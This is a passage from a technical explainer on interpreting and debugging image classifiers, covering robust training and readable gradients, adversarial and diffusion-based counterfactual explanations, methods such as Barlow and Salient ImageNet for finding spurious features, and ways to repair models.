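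Researchers measured readability by comparing each gradient with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can indicate which change would make an image more probable. The resemblance increased with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. A reviewer should therefore not assume that the most robust network available will give the clearest explanations.

Another test used handwritten digits with an added letter A that had nothing to do with the label. An ordinary network was more sensitive to noise on the digit than to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for a robust network. The researchers knew in advance that the letter was irrelevant, so this test gives better evidence than the photographs do that robust gradients mark what matters for the class.

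### Does robustness cause readable gradients?

There is good evidence that robust training causes gradients to become readable, because researchers have compared networks trained on the same data with and without it. The effect appears with several training methods. Tsipras and colleagues found it with adversarial training, Kaur and colleagues with randomised smoothing, and Etmann and colleagues with a gradient penalty. Ganz, Kawar and Elad tested the reverse in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). Srinivas and colleagues summarise the result as showing that training a network to have approximately readable gradients can make it more robust.

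It is harder to say whether robustness produces readable gradients or is nearly the same property as having them. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small noise, a gradient lies along the surface of realistic images exactly when the model is insensitive to changes off that surface. In the example with 2x₁ + 5x₂, the off-surface part makes up 25/29 of both the squared gradient and the model's average squared response to noise, because the two calculations are the same. An equivalence like this can't show that one property causes the other. The claim that robust training gives neural networks this kind of robustness rests on experiments and arguments from simpler cases.

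"Readable" is also loosely defined. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautioned that claims that robust models are closer to human vision rested mostly on visualisations. Resemblance to a generator's output can at least be measured, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist could use the explanation.

### How to make an adversarial explanation

The smallest change that reverses a decision often shows nothing useful, even on a robust network. Woods and colleagues therefore fix the size of the change in advance and search for the change of that size with the greatest effect on a chosen class:

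1. Choose a class and a distance ρ, measured as RMSE.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in that class with respect to every pixel, and move the image a short step in that direction.
3. Repeat until the change is larger than ρ.
4. Shrink the whole change until it is back within ρ, then follow the gradient again.
5. After a set number of steps, keep the image whose change lies just beyond ρ, and compare it with the original.

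Shrinking the change weakens every part of it in proportion, and the next climb mainly restores the parts that contribute most to the chosen class. Repeating these two steps gradually concentrates a limited amount of change where it has the most effect. The program also recomputes the gradient at every step, so unlike a gradient heatmap, it accounts for the network's nonlinearity.

The positive version of the procedure raises the model's score for the chosen class, and the negative version lowers it. Woods and colleagues applied both to a photograph of a sandwich, using ρ = 0.075. That is about 19 brightness levels out of 256, roughly six times the size of a change that people generally can't see in small photographs.

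| Class and version | What changed |
|---|---|
| Sandwich, positive | A filling like peppers or tomatoes appeared, with the beginnings of lettuce |
| Sandwich, negative | The bun became smoother and rounder |
| Donut, positive | A hole appeared where the bun had a wrinkle |
| Donut, negative | The sandwich lost its round shape |
| Horse, positive | Legs appeared, and a textured patch became a saddle |

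The two donut images together suggest that the round outline already counted towards "donut" and that the missing hole counted against it. But the procedure will draw something for any class, even if the original image contained no trace of it, so a reviewer who saw only the horse version could easily be misled into thinking that the network had nearly mistaken the sandwich for a horse.

### A cat explained as a truck

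Woods and colleagues' most detailed example is a small CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat. Their most robust network, which combined adversarial training with the gradient penalty, classified it correctly. The other class they examined was "truck". The Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two classes were mostly the same, so they didn't show why anything in the picture would suggest a truck.

In the positive explanation for "cat", the animal's body became blacker, with more contrast, and its face almost disappeared. The researchers concluded that the body supported the classification and the face counted against it. They suggested that the face was too small in the image for the network to recognise it as a cat's.

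The positive explanation for "truck" added a truck to the image but preserved the shapes in the corners well. The upper right corner has a strong contrast that resembles the line between a trailer and the sky. The researchers concluded that the image framed the cat the way many training photographs frame trucks.

The network's confidence was 0.31 for the cat version and 0.57 for the truck version. These figures are for the altered images, so 0.57 doesn't mean that the original was probably a truck. Both changes had the same RMSE, so the same amount of change moved the image much further towards a confident "truck" than towards a confident "cat". Woods and colleagues infer that the photograph lies closer to a large region of trucks than to a region of cats. A reviewer who saw only the correct label would not have known how insecure the decision was. A natural next step would be to look for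 other, similarly framed cats that the network does misclassify.

Low confidence in every version of an image can also be informative. The same network classified a photograph of a dog as a frog, partly because of shading on one side of the face. Even after large changes to the photograph, the highest confidence was 0.27. The researchers took this to mean that the photograph was unlike most of the training data.

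Unlike the confidences, which are measured, the account of the face and the corners is an interpretation. A region that stays the same may support the class, or the class score may not depend on it. The positive truck image can't distinguish these possibilities. A negative one could help, because lowering the "truck" score should alter the corners if they support that class. A reviewer could also paint over the cat's face in the original photograph and check whether the confidence in "cat" rises, as the researchers' interpretation implies.

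### The same attack on four networks

Woods and colleagues compared explanations from four CIFAR-10 networks at an RMSE of 0.15, about 38 brightness levels. They had noticed that the Accuracy-Robustness Area was a poor guide to the quality of explanations. Cars and trucks look alike, so a small change may turn one into the other even if the network has learned both classes well. They therefore added a second area, based on the change needed to push confidence in the correct class below 10%, the level of a random guess among ten classes.

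| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy-Robustness Area | Area to random guess | Explanations at RMSE 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 | Static |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 | Beginnings of features, but "car" and "cat" look much the same |
| Gradient penalty | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 | Clear features |
| Both | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 | Clear features |

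The two networks with clear explanations differ noticeably in the first area but hardly at all in the second, so the second seems to be the better guide to clarity. Woods and colleagues suggest that adversarial training stabilises the scores only in the steepest direction, while the penalty stabilises their whole surface. That may be right, but the penalty is not essential, because Tsipras and colleagues obtained recognisable classes with adversarial training alone.

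The judgement of clarity is the weakest part of the comparison because the researchers made it themselves. In one set of explanations for ten classes, they preferred the combined network's version for seven, and they say the question deserves a study with human operators. The clear explanations also came from networks that were about 24 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one. Robust networks have become more accurate since 2019, but these figures don't establish how clear the newer networks' explanations would be.

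An attack on an ordinary network can still show which parts of an image affected the decision, even if the changes don't form recognizable shapes. Rahnama and Tseng (2021), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks*, divide the image into segments and mark those with the highest density of strongly changed pixels. To check that these pixels mattered, they attacked only parts of each image. On an ImageNet network, accuracy fell to 7% when they attacked only the 30% of values that the original attack had changed most, but was still 88% when they attacked only the other 70%. The method produces a heatmap, so it has the same limitations as other heatmaps.

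### Keeping the ordinary model and adding a generator

Engineers can also leave the classifier as it is and use an image generator to produce realistic counterfactual explanations. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a realistic picture step by step. The classifier guides the image towards the target class, while the generator keeps the changes realistic.

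*FiRe* (2026) outlines how these methods developed. DiME was the first to guide the removal of noise with the gradient of the target class, which moves the image towards that class as it becomes clearer. ACE starts from an ordinary attack and uses the diffusion model to turn the attack's noise into a meaningful change. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) adds that ACE filters out adversarial directions by passing the classifier's gradients through the steps that add and remove noise. FastDiME saves computing time by estimating the finished image in a single step, but errors in the estimate can make the classifier's gradients unstable.

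Two methods rely more on sources outside the classifier. *DocVCE* (2025), which produces counterfactuals for scanned documents, describes one that combines the classifier's gradient with that of a second, robust classifier. The other keeps only gradients that pass a consensus test meant to remove adversarial ones.

Work in 2026 has focused on making the changes smaller, faster and easier to control. *MaskDiME* (2026) needs no additional training and confines changes to regions selected with the help of the classifier's gradients. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods are fragile because they depend on separate classifiers that must work reliably on noisy images. Their model lets a user switch a named concept on or off, and changes only the most relevant parts of the picture. On CelebA,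 a collection of celebrity portraits, it reversed predictions at least as often as the methods they compared it with, and its images stayed closer to the originals.

Using a generator avoids the loss of accuracy that comes with robust training. It also suits reviewers who want to know which realistic images would be classified differently, since the model will mostly receive realistic images. But a more realistic image does not necessarily reflect more faithfully how the model makes its decisions.

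### Does the explanation describe the model in use?

Suppose a hospital uses an accurate, ordinary network and trains a robust one on the same films only to produce explanations. The robust network is a substitute, so its explanations describe its own decisions rather than the ordinary network's. Tsipras and colleagues argue that robust and ordinary networks learn fundamentally different features. In their artificial task, the ordinary classifier uses only the 10,000 weak inputs and the robust one uses only the strong input, yet they give the same answer about 95% of the time. A reviewer who judged the substitute by how often it agreed with the original would be misled, like the law students who saw the rules that concealed a bail model's use of race.

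In practice, a substitute often gives a different answer from the model it is meant to explain. The clean accuracies of the ordinary and combined CIFAR-10 networks differ by 23.8 percentage points, so the two must have disagreed on at least 23.8% of the test photographs. For those photographs, the substitute would explain a decision that the ordinary network did not make.

The most direct solution is to use the robust model for the decisions as well. The attack is then run on the model that makes the decisions, and the confidences it produces are that model's own. People can still misinterpret the result, as with the cat's face, but they are at least interpreting the right network. Whether this is worth the lost accuracy depends on the task.

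When a generator produces the altered image, the classifier being explained is the one in use, and anyone can confirm that it puts the new image in a different class. But this doesn't show which part of the change was responsible. Suppose a nodule classifier relies on a marker that appears on films from one hospital, where nodules are common. A generator trained on the same films may have learned that the marker and the nodule go together, so when it is used to produce a film without a nodule, it removes both. The radiologist notices that the nodule is gone and concludes that the classifier relies on the nodule, although removing the marker alone would have changed the classification.

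The generator can also hide what the classifier responds to. If the classifier uses a fine pattern that the generator smooths away, no counterfactual will show it. Ilyas and colleagues warned about this omission. Their mislabelling experiment indicates that such patterns also help to classify ordinary photographs, so the omission may matter even when the classifier is not under attack.

Gradients borrowed from a robust classifier can give a misleading explanation of an ordinary classifier's decision. Suppose each step is 30 degrees away from the ordinary classifier's gradient, tilted towards the robust one's. The step raises the ordinary classifier's score at 87% of the maximum rate (cos 30° = 0.87), so the method will probably change the class. But the step also has a component, half its length (sin 30° = 0.5), that has no local effect on that score. The recognisable shapes could come entirely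 from this component, while the other component, invisible to a human reviewer, changes the decision.

The usual evaluations would not reveal this. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* observes that earlier work on image counterfactuals has mainly measured how small the change is and how realistic the result looks. The film without the marker or the nodule could score well on both. It is also a weak counterfactual, because it may not be the closest film with a different classification.

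A reviewer can still draw hypotheses from either kind of explanation and test them on the model in use. For the nodule classifier, the reviewer would remove only the nodule from one copy of the film and only the marker from another, then compare the outputs. The edits are best made by hand or with a tool that has no access to the classifier's gradients, because an edit guided by those gradients may contain an invisible attack as well as the visible change. An edit of similar size elsewhere in the film serves as a control.

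A robust substitute is most likely to help explain an ordinary model's fault when the fault lies in the training data, because both models learned from the same images. When Woods and colleagues altered images to make their robust ImageNet networks predict "great white shark", the attack added water more than anything else. Many of the shark photographs are mostly water, and few other classes have photographs like that. An ordinary network trained on these photographs could have learned the same shortcut. To find out, a reviewer would have to test it on images of sharks out of water and of water with no sharks.

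## Finding systematic faults with human reviewers

Woods and colleagues noticed the water around the great white sharks by looking at altered images of a single class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes with about 1,300 training photographs each, so nobody can check every class this way. A reviewer needs a method that sorts a model's errors into a few groups and shows what the images in each group share.

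People can look for systematic faults by labelling every image with attributes such as the weather or the lighting, then comparing error rates across those attributes. This takes a lot of work and finds only faults that match an attribute somebody thought to label. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method called Barlow that takes the attributes from a robust network instead.

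### The Barlow workflow

Barlow uses two networks. One is the model under inspection, an ordinary ResNet-50 in the main examples. The other is an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that only supplies attributes. Its second-to-last layer has 2,048 units, so it produces 2,048 numbers for each photograph, which take the place of human labels. Each number is the activation of one unit and is called a neural feature. In a robust network, a neural feature often responds to one visual pattern, such as a buckle or a dog collar.

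The rest of the method deals with one class at a time:

1. Collect either all images labelled with the class, to study the ones the model misses, or all images the model assigns to the class, to study its false alarms.
2. Record whether the inspected model classified each image correctly.
3. Keep the 20 neural features with the highest mutual information with the errors. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.
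4. Fit a decision tree that predicts errors by asking at most three questions in a row, each of which compares one feature with a threshold.
5. Show a person the images in each leaf, which is an end point of the tree, together with pictures of what the deciding features respond to.

The tree is shallow because people can keep only a few conditions in mind at once. Singla and colleagues judge a leaf by two quantities:

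error rate = errors in the leaf / images in the leaf

error coverage = errors in the leaf / all errors in the set

A leaf with a high error rate but low coverage describes a rare fault. If coverage is high but the error rate is close to the base rate, meaning the error rate of the whole set, the leaf does little to identify a fault. In the tests, a leaf counted as a useful failure mode if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above the base rate and it contained more than 20% of the errors.

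Their example of a purse shows how these numbers fit together. The ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 30.85% of the training photographs labelled "purse". The tree split them by a neural feature that responds to buckles. The figures for the second row and the shares of images follow from the published ones:

| Purse photographs | Share of images | Error rate | Error coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on the buckle feature | 47% | 0.4179 | 64.09% |
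| The rest | 53% | 0.21 | 35.91% |
| All | 100% | 0.3085 | 100% |

The model is therefore about twice as likely to miss a purse when the buckle feature is low. To score a whole tree, Singla and colleagues use the average leaf error rate, which weights each leaf's error rate by its error coverage:

0.4179 × 0.6409 + 0.21 × 0.3591 ≈ 0.3433

This is the average error rate a reviewer would find by picking one of the model's errors at random and looking up the rate for its leaf. The weights add up to 1, so at least one leaf has an error rate as high as the average. The usual measures would not have shown this tree's value. The model classifies more than half of the images in each of the two leaves correctly, so a tree that predicts the likelier outcome would never predict an error, and its recall would be zero.

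The split describes the errors but predicts them poorly, since knowing whether the buckle feature is low reduces the uncertainty about an error only from 0.89 bits to 0.85. The gap between the two error rates is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because with about 1,300 photographs it is about eight times its standard error. In a set of a few hundred X-rays, however, a search through 2,048 features could easily find a split that would not hold for new films, so a reviewer should check it on films not used in the search.

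In the second kind of grouping, the model was wrong 20.9% of the time when it answered "Rhodesian ridgeback", but 31.8% of the time when a dog-collar feature was also low. A collar is not part of a dog, so this feature is spurious. By contrast, a buckle is part of many purses, so Singla and colleagues call it an overemphasised feature, meaning that the model gives too much weight to a legitimate clue. The method does not distinguish spurious features from overemphasised ones, so a human reviewer has to.

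### Showing people what a feature responds to

A reviewer can't interpret a rule such as "feature 1456 is below 0.3641" without knowing what the feature represents. Barlow first shows the images that activate the feature most, but these may have several things in common. For one feature, the images all contained sky, water and ground, and only a heatmap over them showed that the feature responded to the ground. The network computes each neural feature by averaging a grid of values, so the grid can be enlarged to the size of the photograph and used as the heatmap.

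Heatmaps can be ambiguous too. For another feature, the heatmaps marked a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The researchers then used a feature attack, which changes an image in gradient steps to raise one neural feature. An adversarial explanation works the same way but raises a class score. After the attack, limbs and tails stood out against a green background, which suggests that the feature responds to them. The same attack on an ordinary network tends to produce noise, so people can name the features only if they come from a robust network.

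Singla and colleagues tested the pictures on 312 crowd workers, who gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualisations. Asked which view was most useful, the workers chose as follows:

| Most useful view | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Heatmap | 43.18% |
| Feature attack | 17.67% |
| Both | 32.14% |
| None | 7% |

Heatmaps were thus the main aid, but in about half of the answers, workers credited the feature attack at least partly. For more than 800 of the 1,200 features, the workers' average ratings for ease of description and for confidence were both above 3 on a five-point scale. High ratings do not guarantee a correct description, though. Workers could easily give a confident but incomplete description of a feature that responds to two things at once.

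The researchers also gave 14 machine-learning practitioners at Microsoft an hour each with the full workflow. Each participant inspected two groups of images, one chosen because crowd workers had found its features easy to describe and the other at random. All 14 could describe the features of at least one group, and 10 could describe those of both. The other four had trouble with features that combined several things, such as sky and wires, or could not tell how a feature's appearance related to its activation.

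Some of their discoveries were specific enough to act on. One participant noticed that the model used what looked like a hair detector to recognise seat belts, and another noticed that it did well on water jugs only in professional photographs or on clean backgrounds. The remedy participants proposed most often was collecting more varied data. These results are encouraging, but the study had no comparison group using ordinary debugging tools, and nobody checked whether the proposed remedies would work.

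### Whether the model uses the feature

Singla and colleagues point out that when the inspected model is not robust, the features describe the data and are not necessarily part of the model. In the purse example, the ordinary network misses more purses when the robust network detects no buckle, but this doesn't prove that the ordinary network uses buckles to recognize purses. Purses without buckles may more often be soft cloth bags or half hidden under someone's arm, and either could cause the errors.

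A robust network's features can also miss a fault in an ordinary network, because the ordinary network may depend on fine patterns that robust training removes. With one question per tree, Barlow found a useful failure mode for 59.6% of classes in the ordinary ResNet-50 and 97.7% in the robust one. This gap may arise because the robust network's features suit its own errors better. However, the robust network also makes more errors, which makes it easier for a leaf to exceed the base rate by 10 points. The gap also nearly disappeared with three questions per tree, when both figures were about 90%.

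The Microsoft practitioners inspected the robust ResNet-50, so the features they described belonged to the model they were inspecting. This makes the study weaker evidence for the more common case, where a company uses an accurate ordinary network and examines it using features from a robust one.

A reviewer can settle this by painting out the buckle in images of purses the model classifies correctly, the same kind of controlled edit as for the nodule and the hospital marker.

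### Shortcuts that cause no errors

Barlow starts from errors, so it cannot find a shortcut that works on every image in the set. If all photographs of a duck contain water, a model can recognise the duck by the water and never be wrong. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, therefore chose features by their contribution to the robust network's class score, regardless of errors:

importance of feature j for class i = mean activation of j × weight of j in the score for i

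For each of 232 classes, they computed the mean over the images that the robust network assigned to that class and kept the five most important features, which gave 1,160 class-feature pairs.

Five crowd workers then judged each pair. They saw the five images that activated the feature most, with heatmaps and feature attacks, next to a description of the class and three sample photographs. The heatmap for one feature covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the feature attack made clear that the feature responded to the wires. The workers said whether the pattern was part of the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave a reason. The researchers labelled the feature core if most workers chose the main object, and spurious if most chose one of the other two answers.

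The workers labeled 160 of the 1,160 features spurious by vote, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five features were spurious. The count of 93 is probably too low, because spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, which suggests that there were more beyond the five reviewed for each class.

Singla and Feizi avoided labelling every image by hand by applying each feature's label to the 65 images in the class that activated the feature most. A second group of workers compared the top five of these images with the bottom five. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, or 95%, most workers agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing. The resulting dataset, also called Salient ImageNet, has 52,521 images with masks for core and spurious regions.

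The masks make it possible to test any model directly, which goes some way towards closing the gap between the data and the model. Singla and Feizi added random noise z to an image x in proportion to the mask m:

changed image = x + σ(z × m)

A model that relies on core features should lose little accuracy when noise covers a spurious region. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly identified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks). Noise with σ = 0.25 on any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on any core region, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. This is much better evidence of a shortcut than a correlation between a feature and errors would be, because the researchers changed the suspected region and measured the effect on the model's predictions.

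But noise is unusual in photographs, so a model may react to the noise as well as to the loss of the water. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by leaving the images unaltered. It ranks the images in each class by how strongly spurious features are present, then compares a model's accuracy at the two ends of the ranking. For otters, one end shows animals in water and the other shows them on land. All 89 models tested did worse overall on images with weak spurious features, and they tended to struggle with the same classes. The researchers conclude that training data influences such biases far more than the training method does. If so, reviewers can often identify a model's likely biases using features from another network, since both networks learned from similar photographs.

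*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) later extended the labelling to all of ImageNet. Of its 5,000 labelled pairs, 630 were spurious, spread over 357 classes. When checked on more images, the labels held for 96.5% of core features but only 86.8% of spurious ones. The masks are therefore less reliable for spurious features, which are the ones a reviewer looking for shortcuts most needs to see.

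The majority vote decides whether a pattern belongs to the object, so a "spurious" pattern is not necessarily harmful. The same mountain feature is spurious for "ski" and core for "volcano". A flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is good evidence of one when its glare hides the stick. The method misses anything a heatmap cannot locate, such as a person's gender.

The main obstacle for a team with few images is training a robust network. Wang and colleagues found that they could keep the features of a network adversarially trained on ImageNet and fit only a new last layer to the task, which takes minutes. On a set of celebrity portraits, this method revealed that skin colour could influence how the network classified hair colour. They did not test the method on X-rays, where features learned from everyday photographs may fit less well.

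### Reading the model's own last layer

In another approach, the reviewer examines the inspected network's own features. The last layer of an image network computes each class score as a weighted sum of these features. In a ResNet-50, every class score depends on 2,048 features, too many for anyone to examine. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, replaced this dense layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are zero, and left the rest of the network unchanged.

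They fitted it with a standard statistical method called the elastic net, which minimises

prediction error + λ × [ (1 − α)/2 × sum of squared weights + α × sum of absolute weights ]

The absolute-value term pushes weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer features. Varying λ produces a series of layers, and the researchers chose the sparsest one whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough.

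Looking at the ten highest-weighted features of a dense layer would be simpler, but it would give a misleading picture. Wong and colleagues measured the accuracy of both kinds of layer with all their features, with only the top ten, and with only the others:

| ImageNet network and last layer | All features | Top ten | The others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, dense | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |
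| Adversarially trained, dense | 61.2% | 29.0% | 34.7% |
| Adversarially trained, sparse | 60.0% | 45.8% | 19.8% |

In the ordinary network, the top ten features of the sparse layer account for nearly all of the accuracy. With the dense layer, the network is almost as accurate without the top ten features as it is with only those ten.

To test whether people understand a sparse layer better than a dense one, the researchers showed crowd workers five features that a layer used for a class, with their weights, but did not name the class. Without the name, workers could not answer from their own knowledge of what the object looks like. They chose which of three photographs matched the features best, and an answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest confidence for the class. Workers were correct 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, while guessing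 would give 33%. The study covered about 1,000 tasks for each layer, and the difference between the layers is far larger than the margin of error of about 3 points.

The researchers also studied individual errors. Setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse network's misclassifications. The researchers showed workers such images with pictures of two features, the top one for the wrong class and the top one for the right class, again without naming either. Workers said the feature behind the error was present in the image in about 70% of cases, and that it was the better match in 60%. When the researchers replaced that feature with a random one, the figures fell to 17% and 11%. People can therefore often see why the network made an error, such as classifying an image of something else as "maracas" because it contained red tips. But this applies only to errors that can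 be traced to a single feature, which are a minority.

Wong and colleagues also tested suspected shortcuts by editing photographs. Workers had described one feature the sparse network used for "ballplayer" as a chain-link fence and one it used for "snorkel" as water. Adding a fence to photographs of other things changed the network's answer to "ballplayer", and adding water changed it to "snorkel". The same inspection of a text toxicity classifier showed that a correction had reversed its bias instead of removing it.

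These features belong to the model under inspection, so the main doubt about Barlow doesn't apply to them. But pictures of an ordinary network's features are often hard to read, possibly because ordinary networks use patterns that people can't see. Wong and colleagues therefore took the pictures in their main examples from adversarially trained networks. This means a reviewer has to accept a less accurate network to get readable pictures. In the table, the top ten features also explain less of the adversarially trained network's accuracy than of the ordinary network's.

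A sparse layer also changes the model, so a hospital would have to use the changed model for the decisions as well as the explanations. Adding the layer reduced the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy by less than two percentage points.

### Replacing the labeller or the robust network

Most work since 2025 uses vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to do the naming and sorting. Because these models can label a photograph "dog collar" without a feature attack, a robust network is unnecessary.

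*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts in chatbots that accept images. GPT-4 lists up to 32 cues, which are things that often appear near an object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is present. The program then asks the chatbot whether it can see the object in the top and bottom photographs of each ranking. On photographs from COCO, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when the most influential cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. The cues also made it report objects that were not there more often, in 11.2% of photographs with the cue and 1.4% without it. Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, had smaller but still substantial gaps on COCO.

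The comparison uses the inspected model's own answers, so it measures that model's behaviour. But it compares different photographs, and a fire hydrant in a warehouse, for example, may be harder to recognise because of the lighting. The program also reports the largest gap it finds for each object, which tends to exaggerate the effect, although the gaps exceeded those of a random baseline. People agreed with the object detector in 93% of checks on COCO and 90% on ImageNet. The filter removes suspected shortcuts that a detector can't find reliably, such as sunlight, so a clean result doesn't prove that there is no shortcut.

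*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) looks for biases in the training images without using a classifier's errors or a human labeller. It uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from the image encoder CLIP. It tests whether a feature is core to a class by hiding the region where the feature is active, then hiding everything else instead, and recording how CLIP's confidence in the class changes each time. Features that matter little but appear unusually often with the class count as biases. For instance, about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on a beach. On a test with known biases, 73% to 74% of the images the method retrieved contained the correct bias, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

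This automated judgement has a weakness that crowd workers don't share. If CLIP recognises turtles partly by the sand, hiding the beach will lower its confidence, and the program may label the beach as core. This is a realistic worry because *Core Risk Minimization* found that CLIP models used without further training were highly susceptible to spurious features. Like Barlow's features, Choi and Lim's results describe a dataset, so somebody still has to test the model to find out whether it has learned a bias in the data.

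Other methods keep Barlow's starting point and look for groups of errors, now usually called error slices. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simple version. The program converts each test image into a list of numbers, subtracts the average for its class, which leaves mainly the surroundings, and groups similar images. A vision-language model then describes each group in five words. *GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the order for object detection, where faults often depend on how objects are arranged. A language model first proposes possible faults, and a statistical test then checks them against the errors.

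For chest X-rays, the most relevant of these is *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which also uses radiology reports and patient records. A fault may depend on the patient's age or the angle of the film, which a report may include even when the image does not show it clearly. *CB-SLICE* (2026) ties the explanation more closely to the inspected model. It can trace an error to the named concepts the model got wrong because it works on concept bottleneck models, but most deployed classifiers are not built this way.

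Programs can also run the kind of editing test that Wong and colleagues did by hand. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) uses an image generator whose internal controls each change roughly one property of a picture. Its program, Detect, finds the controls that most affect the inspected model and moves them one at a time. A vision-language model then compares the pictures before and after, and classifies the change as relevant or irrelevant to the task by majority vote over several examples. If a classifier for glasses loses at least 40% of its class score when only the eyebrows change, Detect reports a spurious feature. It found such shortcuts in classifiers with more than 99% accuracy. The controls are not perfectly separate, so a change to the eyebrows may also alter the shading around the eyes.

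Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automate more of the reviewer's reasoning in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*. Their agent, a language model with image tools, guesses what feature a model relies on, creates images with and without it, and revises the guess if the model's scores don't fit. It concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. That would be dangerous in a car, because the detector could miss people crossing elsewhere, where drivers are least prepared for them.

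Li and colleagues tested the agent on 130 models with known dependencies built in, which is a stricter test than asking people whether an explanation seems helpful. The agent did less well on dependencies that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when the wearer is a man. They suspect that it inherited confirmation bias from its language model. In ten further models with two dependencies each, the agent found both in four of the five models that required the two together, but in only one of the five where either was enough. It probably stops looking once it has found one sufficient cause, and a human reviewer could easily make the same mistake.

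Similar searches now cover systems that do more than classify. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains one model to ask questions that another answers wrongly. It found 126 failures, compared with 109 for the best alternative. *ProbeAgent* (2026) studies AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. It groups their failures by suspected cause, then creates new tasks that preserve that cause and checks whether the agent fails again. Across 22 agent configurations, it explained 1,244 failures and condensed them into 536 descriptions, which is still a lot for a person to read.

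Wang and colleagues concluded that software could do the labelling in their method, but they preferred to keep a person because someone has to decide which cues a model should ignore. Almost anyone can make that decision for glasses or turtles, and a vision-language model can often imitate it. The decision is harder in medicine, where Chen and colleagues warn that general-purpose models cannot reliably judge which changes in an image matter. They recommend a version of Detect without this step for medical images. On a chest X-ray, a program could find that the nodule classifier responds to a bright spot near a rib, but a radiologist would have to say whether the spot is a calcified nodule or a nipple shadow.

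## Repairing the model and checking the repair

When a radiologist recognises a supposed nodule as a nipple shadow, the hospital knows what is wrong with the classifier, but somebody still has to change it. An engineer can use the radiologist's knowledge to alter the training data, the training rule or the network's last layer. The best choice depends on what the reviewer can supply and what the network has already learned:

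| Repair | What the reviewer supplies | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Remove or correct data | The words, images or labels at fault | Removal loses little real evidence |
| Add data | Examples that break the misleading pattern | Such examples exist and are affordable |
| Label generated images | A judgement on each attacked image | Data are scarce and small changes fool the model |
| Penalise or disturb marked regions | A mask over the irrelevant part of each image | The shortcut has a visible location |
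| Retrain the last layer | A small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't predict the class | The network already detects the core feature but gives it too little weight |

### Removing, adding and relabelling data

Removal works well for text, because a program can delete every occurrence of a word. Woods and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, trained classifiers to sort newsgroup posts into "Atheism" and "Christianity". Crowd workers with no background in machine learning looked at LIME's explanations and marked words that influenced the classifier but shouldn't have. The researchers deleted those words from the data, trained new classifiers and repeated the process several times. By the end they had removed about 200 words on average, and real-world accuracy had risen from about 57% to 70%. It reached 73% when an algorithm chose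 which posts to explain.

Images are harder to clean this way. In *Core Risk Minimization*, Singla and colleagues cite a pneumonia classifier that Zech and colleagues examined in 2018. It had learned to recognise particular hospital systems, for example from a metal token on the film, and did poorly on films from new hospitals. Discarding every film with a token could also discard many pneumonia cases. A better repair would be to add films of pneumonia without the token and of healthy lungs with it. Wong and colleagues similarly suggest adding photographs of maracas without red tips to the training data of a network that took red tips as a sign of maracas.

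Some apparent model errors are caused by the labels. Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet models were on average 54.2% less accurate on photographs labelled "car wheel" when the spurious feature, the metal body of the car, was prominent. Many of these photographs show a whole car, so a model that answers "car" is reasonable but is marked wrong. In the five classes where prominent spurious features reduced accuracy most, 80% of the photographs with the strongest spurious features contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the weakest. Relabelling or cropping these photographs is a better repair than training the network to ignore cars.

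### Labelling attacked images

Adversarial training keeps the original label on every attacked image, which is safe only while the changes are small. A larger change may make a cat really look like a dog, so a person has to check the image. In 2019, Woods and colleagues built an interface for these checks. It attacked training images until the network favoured a wrong class by 50 percentage points over the next most likely class. A person then marked each image as unchanged, unsure or no longer the original class. The researchers added the unchanged images to the training data and trained a new network from scratch.

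They measured the effect with the Accuracy-Robustness Area, which combines accuracy and resistance to attack:

| Training data | Area | Relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 0.0129 | 1.00 |
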